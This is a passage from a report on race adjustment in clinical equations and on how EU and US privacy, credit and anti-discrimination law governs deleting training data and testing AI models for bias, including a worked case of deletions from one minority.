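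A more accurate estimate of kidney function doesn't necessarily give Black and White patients equal time to prepare. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) describes a study of how long patients took to reach kidney failure. With the combined equation, Black patients took an average of 21 months and White patients 26. The gap was not statistically significant, but it was wider than with the race-free creatinine equation, so the researchers preferred the creatinine equation for transplant waiting lists. That equation is less accurate but may be fairer here, perhaps because Black patients' kidneys fail faster.

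Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, looked for what race stands in for in the lung equations. They studied 159,893 adults without known lung disease in Britain and the United States. Standing height explained little of the difference between Black and White participants, but sitting height, which reflects the length of the trunk, explained up to a further 26%. They fitted equations to the British data and tested them in both countries, then added race to see how much it still helped. The table shows the average error for Black participants:

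| Inputs besides age and sex | Britain: error without race | Britain: reduction from adding race | United States: error without race | United States: reduction from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.75 liters | 47.4% | 0.62 liters | 29.5% |
| Height and sitting height | 0.68 liters | 42.6% | 0.55 liters | 20.5% |
| Height, sitting height and waist | 0.65 liters | 40.3% | 0.47 liters | 0.9% |

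Adding two body measurements to the equations cut the error for Black Americans by about a quarter, and adding race as well made almost no further difference. In Britain, adding race still cut the error by 40%, so the measurements had captured only a small part of what race was a proxy for there. The American result may also partly reflect a race term that Shah and colleagues fitted to British participants and that suited Americans less well. For Hispanic Americans, whom the race-based equations had to class as "Other", including race increased the error by 22% to 36% in the three versions shown.

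Current income, education and exposure to smoke or polluted air explained little of the difference once the researchers had accounted for body size. Shah and colleagues suggest that the harm may come from exposure over a lifetime, especially in childhood, which a single survey doesn't capture. If so, they acknowledge, their measure of accuracy is flawed, because an equation scores well by matching the lung function of people who seem healthy, some of whom may have undiagnosed damage. They recommend testing the equations against later illness and death instead.

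## What the law requires of deletion and equal treatment

Hospitals that removed race from their equations were mostly following medical guidance, but a lender or a speech service also has to follow privacy, credit and discrimination law. Privacy law can require it to delete people's records, and privacy or credit law can bar it from recording race. Discrimination law can make it liable if its model then serves one group worse. These duties come from separate statutes, most of which are older than the models they affect.

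### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure, but only on listed grounds. A company must delete personal data if it no longer needs them for the purpose it collected them for, if it processed them unlawfully, or if the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using them.

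Instead of asking for consent, many companies rely on "legitimate interest", which allows them to use a person's data if their reasons outweigh that person's interests. The person can object, and the company must then delete the data unless it can show overriding reasons.

Article 17 also has exceptions. A company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, to defend a legal claim, or for research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. A bank that must keep loan files to comply with money-laundering rules can therefore refuse to erase them. But the exception covers only that purpose, so it doesn't entitle the bank to continue training a credit model with the files.

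France's data protection authority, the CNIL, tells AI developers in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) that they don't have to keep identifying details just to answer later requests. If a company must blur faces in photographs to protect privacy, it need not store the originals so that people can find themselves. People may supply a username or a copy of the picture to help the company find their data.

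The CNIL also recommends leaving a reasonable time between assembling the data and training the model, so that people can object. Objections made in that time don't require retraining, but the model can still be less accurate for a small group if many of its members object, because it learns from less of their data.

### Requests aimed at a trained model

Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them by querying it, is insignificant, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators decide this case by case. If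 a company trained a model on personal data it processed unlawfully, they can order the company to delete those data or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

The CNIL accepts that the developer of a neural network can usually show that it can't find a particular person in the model's parameters, because training spreads the effect of each record across many parameters. Some simpler models, such as support vector machines, store a few of their training examples, so the developer can find a person whose record is among them. For generative models, the CNIL recommends that developers prepare a list of questions to test what the model has memorized about someone who makes a request.

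When someone asks for their data to be deleted from a model covered by the GDPR, the CNIL expects a developer that still has the training data to consider retraining without that person's data, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure would do. Developers can handle several requests in one periodic retraining. They normally have one month to respond, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. They must then give customers the new version, if necessary under a contract that requires customers to use it.

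This is a looser standard than the one in the machine-unlearning literature, which requires that deleted records have no influence on the model. A speech recognizer that outputs only words might reveal nothing about the people whose recordings trained it, in which case the law may not require any change to it. But in the experiment by Ok and colleagues, an attacker with access to the recognizer's internal features could often tell whose recordings it had trained on. Whether the chance of identifying someone this way is "insignificant" could depend on whether the company publishes the model or only sells transcripts.

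According to the CNIL, the decision to retrain depends on balancing the requester's privacy against the company's freedom to do business. That balance doesn't include the effect on other people who share the requester's accent or ethnicity.

### Sensitive data and indirect discrimination

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) compares this list with the six characteristics that EU equality directives protect. Disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin and sexual orientation are on both lists, but age and gender are not special categories. A company can therefore compare its model's errors for men and women under the ordinary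 privacy rules, but needs an exception to do the same for ethnic groups.

One exception is explicit consent, but van Bekkum argues that organizations often can't obtain it validly. Someone who needs a loan, for example, may not feel free to refuse.

The law is less clear about accents. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because the name can reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a speech company that labels recordings by accent may also be processing sensitive data, because an accent can reveal ethnic origin. The ruling didn't concern accents, so this is an inference.

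The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The victim doesn't have to prove intent. The directive covers goods and services offered to the public, so it can apply to a loan or a transcription service. Another directive covers sex discrimination. For age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, the main EU directive covers only employment, though many national laws go further.

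Van Bekkum gives an example based on an audit in the Netherlands. An agency that pays student grants wants to find students who falsely claim to live away from home. Its model uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. Any of these could be a proxy for ethnicity, but the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' ethnicity. Article 9 therefore makes it hard to measure a disparity that equality law forbids.

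### The bias-detection exception after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 was meant to resolve this conflict. It requires the providers (developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to check their data for bias and correct any they find. Article 10(5) let them use special categories of data for this purpose where strictly necessary.

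Article 10(5) no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The conditions are the same as before:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
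3. Only authorized people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

The exception in Article 10(5) covered only the providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to the organizations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of any other AI system or model. They may use sensitive data to look for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union gives the example of scoring tools for permits and licenses, which can shut a group out of public services if they are biased. A speech recognizer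 for the general public can now qualify, although it would not normally count as high-risk. This part of the article doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the proposal in January 2026. They recommended keeping the use of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text uses "strictly necessary" for both high-risk and other systems.

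The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. To let developers prepare, it did not postpone the exception. A company that scores creditworthiness may therefore already use ethnicity data to look for bias, but the AI Act won't require it to look for bias until December 2027. The duty not to discriminate applies in the meantime.

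Some of the conditions are hard to reconcile with deletion requests. Suppose that a company corrects its model in January and deletes the ethnicity data, as condition 5 requires. In June, 50 members of one minority ask for deletion and the company retrains the model. The bias may come back, but the company can't detect it without collecting ethnicity data again and justifying the collection. It would need the same data to reweight the remaining records. Condition 4 could also obstruct independent audits if an auditor working under the company's instructions counts as another party.

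Permission to use the data doesn't make every correction lawful. A lender that set a lower cutoff for one ethnic group would be treating people differently because of their ethnicity. EU law generally allows this only as "positive action", which means measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. Legal scholars are still working out how the rules on using the data fit with the rules on positive action. *Processing special categories of personal data* (2026), for example, examines whether the exception in Article 10(5) was a positive-action measure under EU and Spanish law.

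### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A second part of the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR but is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament should agree its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The two must then negotiate a final text.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council wants to let companies rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, while people keep the right to object. Training data could contain special categories of personal data only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

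The rule is meant to protect privacy, but it could also lead developers to remove text it doesn't cover. To find sensitive data in billions of web pages, a developer would probably need automated filters that look for text about religion, illness or sexuality. A crude filter could remove harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, as the word list used for C4 did. The rule would apply only to data about identifiable people, not to every page about a group, so a more careful filter could avoid much of this loss.

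### Deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, with exceptions that include legal obligations and some research. More than a dozen other states have similar laws. Since 2025, California's statute has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, so residents can argue that a deletion request applies to a model.

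These laws mostly don't cover lenders. California exempts information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and many other states exempt financial institutions altogether. Federal credit rules also require lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. A deletion request that would succeed with a speech service may therefore fail with a bank.

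The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made some companies delete whole models. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, had to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photographs. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years, and to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them.

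Deleting a whole model, unlike unlearning some of its training records, cannot leave behind a version that works worse for some people than for others, but everyone loses whatever benefit the model gave. Both companies settled, so no court had to rule on whether the FTC could impose these deletions over a company's objection.

The FTC is now less likely to act on unequal errors. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that in August 2026 the agency stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, under federal antidiscrimination law. The FTC's case against Rite Aid rested on its power over unfair business practices, so the change doesn't necessarily rule out a similar case.

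### Race in American credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. However, lenders must ask for this information on home mortgage applications so that regulators can monitor the lenders. Any lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants why it is asking and that they don't have to answer.

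Other lenders who want to check for bias usually estimate race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, described a common method in 2014. It combines the applicant's surname with the area where they live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a neighborhood's share of the country's Black population is three times its share of the country's White population. The odds that a resident with this surname is Black are (40/60) × 3 = 2, or a probability of 67%.

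Errors in these estimates tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants. If 70% of the people whom the method labels Black are Black, and 90% of those it labels White are White, the lender will measure rejection rates of 27% and 21%. The gap appears to be 6 points instead of 10. This assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to who is rejected. If they are related, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

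Regulation B also bars lenders from using race to decide who gets credit. A lender therefore can't use a separate cutoff for each group, even where doing so would eliminate every error, as in the cutoff example. Special-purpose credit programs, designed for groups that lenders had underserved, were a partial exception. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that a new CFPB rule practically eliminates these programs at for-profit lenders.

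The same rule also changed how Regulation B treats disparate impact. The regulation used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender had no sufficient business justification. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the rule expressly eliminated this test, effective 21 July 2026.

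The rule doesn't settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

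Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. One is in the federal court in Washington, D.C., according to NCLC. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, represented by NCLC's lawyers, filed the other on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if a court strikes the rule down, the Act protects lenders who followed the rule in good faith from liability for doing so.

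Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that this law prohibits disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, since liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

### When the requests come mostly from one minority

Suppose a company, such as a speech service or a lender, trains a model on records from 5,000 members of a majority and 200 members of an ethnic minority, as in the earlier example of skewed deletions. Fifty members of the minority ask the company to delete their records. The company retrains without those records, and the model makes more errors for the minority than before.

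| Question | Speech service in the EU | Lender in the EU | Speech service in California | Lender in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must it delete the training records? | Yes, if it relied on consent | Yes, unless it shows overriding reasons, but it keeps the loan files that the law requires | Usually | Usually not |
| Could worse service be illegal without intent? | Yes, if the group is an ethnic group in law | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, under federal law | Yes for mortgages, disputed for other credit |
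| Who has to prove it? | The customer shows facts that suggest discrimination, then the company must disprove it | The same | The customer | Mostly the customer |

The EU speech service must remove the 50 people's recordings from its training data, and from its test data if it relied on consent for those copies too. It can't use the recordings in the next version, but whether it has to retrain the current recognizer depends on whether that recognizer contains personal data.

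#### What it may keep for testing

Before deleting the recordings, the company can calculate the recognizer's error rate for the minority and keep the result. An error rate for 200 people isn't personal data as long as nobody can work out an individual's figures from it. But that rate applies only to the old model, and testing the new one requires recordings.

Keeping the 50 people's recordings for that purpose would be difficult to justify. Article 4a lifts the ban on processing sensitive data, but doesn't clearly override a person's right to erasure. The company would also have to show that other data wouldn't be enough, which would be hard because it still has 150 speakers and could recruit volunteers. Under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, a company can't switch to another legal ground when someone withdraws consent. An EU lender that relied on legitimate interest has a better argument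 for keeping records, particularly after December 2027, when the AI Act will require it to look for bias. It could then claim that it needs the records to meet a legal obligation, though this argument is untested.

Deletion also makes the test less precise. If the model's error rate for the minority is 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points in either direction with 200 people and 6.4 points with 150. The 1.09-point increase estimated for such a group in the earlier example would be far too small to detect. Running the old and new models on the same people would be more sensitive, but the company could do this only if it may still keep the old model.

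#### Whether the worse service is unlawful

In the EU, a member of the minority could claim indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice has interpreted the law broadly in some respects, holding in 2015 that a disadvantage doesn't have to be serious or obvious to count. In that case, an electricity company in Bulgaria had put its meters at least six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read.

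The Court has been stricter about what counts as an ethnic group. In 2017 it found no ethnic discrimination by a Danish lender that asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighboring countries. It reasoned that country of birth is only one of several factors, including language, religion and traditions, that can define an ethnic group. People who share only an accent might therefore not count as an ethnic group.

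The customer must first show facts from which a court can presume discrimination. This is hard because one person can't see how well the service works for everyone else. The Court has ruled that a rejected job applicant has no right to see the employer's information about other candidates, but that a refusal to provide any information can count against the employer. The same reasoning could help a customer whose speech service won't publish its error rates. It would help less if the company has no ethnicity data and so has nothing to disclose.

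Once a court presumes discrimination, the company must prove that it didn't discriminate or that it had a sufficient justification. It would probably argue that the GDPR forced it to delete the records. Complying with privacy law is a legitimate aim, but the company would also have to show that the worse service was necessary. The GDPR required it to delete 50 people's data, but didn't require it to release the retrained model without repairing it. The company could have recruited new speakers, given the remaining records more weight, or delayed the release. Its defense would be stronger if the group were so small that nobody else volunteered and no repair worked.

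The company probably couldn't refuse the requests to protect the rest of the minority. None of the exceptions in Article 17 mentions fairness to other people, and it would be odd to make members of a disadvantaged group leave their data in place for the group's sake when members of the majority may withdraw theirs.

This analysis applies settled rules to a situation that no court appears to have ruled on, in which deletions under privacy law cause the disadvantage that a customer complains about.

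In the US, the conflict rarely arises for lenders, because they seldom have to delete anything. If a mortgage lender chose to delete something, a claimant under the Fair Housing Act would have to identify the policy that caused a disparity, and couldn't rely on statistics alone. The lender would then have to show that the policy served a legitimate interest. The claimant could still win by showing that a less harmful policy would have served that interest as well.

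A lender that retrains with more weight on the remaining minority records would be using race to build the model, and a White applicant might claim that this was intentional discrimination. The lender could more safely collect more data from everyone, or choose the model with the smallest disparity among equally accurate ones.

A California speech service has to delete recordings, but it faces little federal legal risk for making more errors for some groups of speakers than others. The main federal laws against racial discrimination that could apply to it either require proof of intent or cover only certain kinds of business. Someone with a speech disorder may have a stronger claim, because disability law can require a business to make reasonable changes to its service.

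### Keeping sensitive data to test for bias

The argument for keeping sensitive data is that companies can't find out whether they discriminate without it. Rouzer cites a finding that, as of 2023, American lenders still rejected applicants of color for home mortgages more often than White applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Researchers can make such comparisons because mortgage lenders have to record race. For credit cards and car loans, researchers usually have to estimate it.

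*The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, sets out the arguments against letting companies use sensitive data to correct bias. Merely storing such data threatens people's privacy and can lead to further stigma and discrimination, and companies could use an exception as a pretext for collecting it. Methods for building fair systems are also immature, so a company might collect data on people's ethnicity and still be unable to correct the bias in its model.

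In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for how it used nationality data in administering childcare benefits. The tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that scored the risk of errors and fraud. Nationality isn't a special category under the GDPR, but the case shows how information held for one purpose can be misused in decisions about people.

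Deleting the labels removes the most accurate source of information about ethnicity, but some danger remains because a company can often infer ethnicity from names, addresses or voices. A practical compromise is to allow sensitive data for testing but ban their use in decisions about individuals. British law has done this since 2018 through an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity. Article 4a has a similar purpose, with stricter conditions on access and deletion. Such limits work only if regulators enforce them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has kept its test data separate.

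The objection that correction may fail is weaker, because a company that measures a disparity it can't fix still learns that it should not use the model for that group, or should offer a human alternative.
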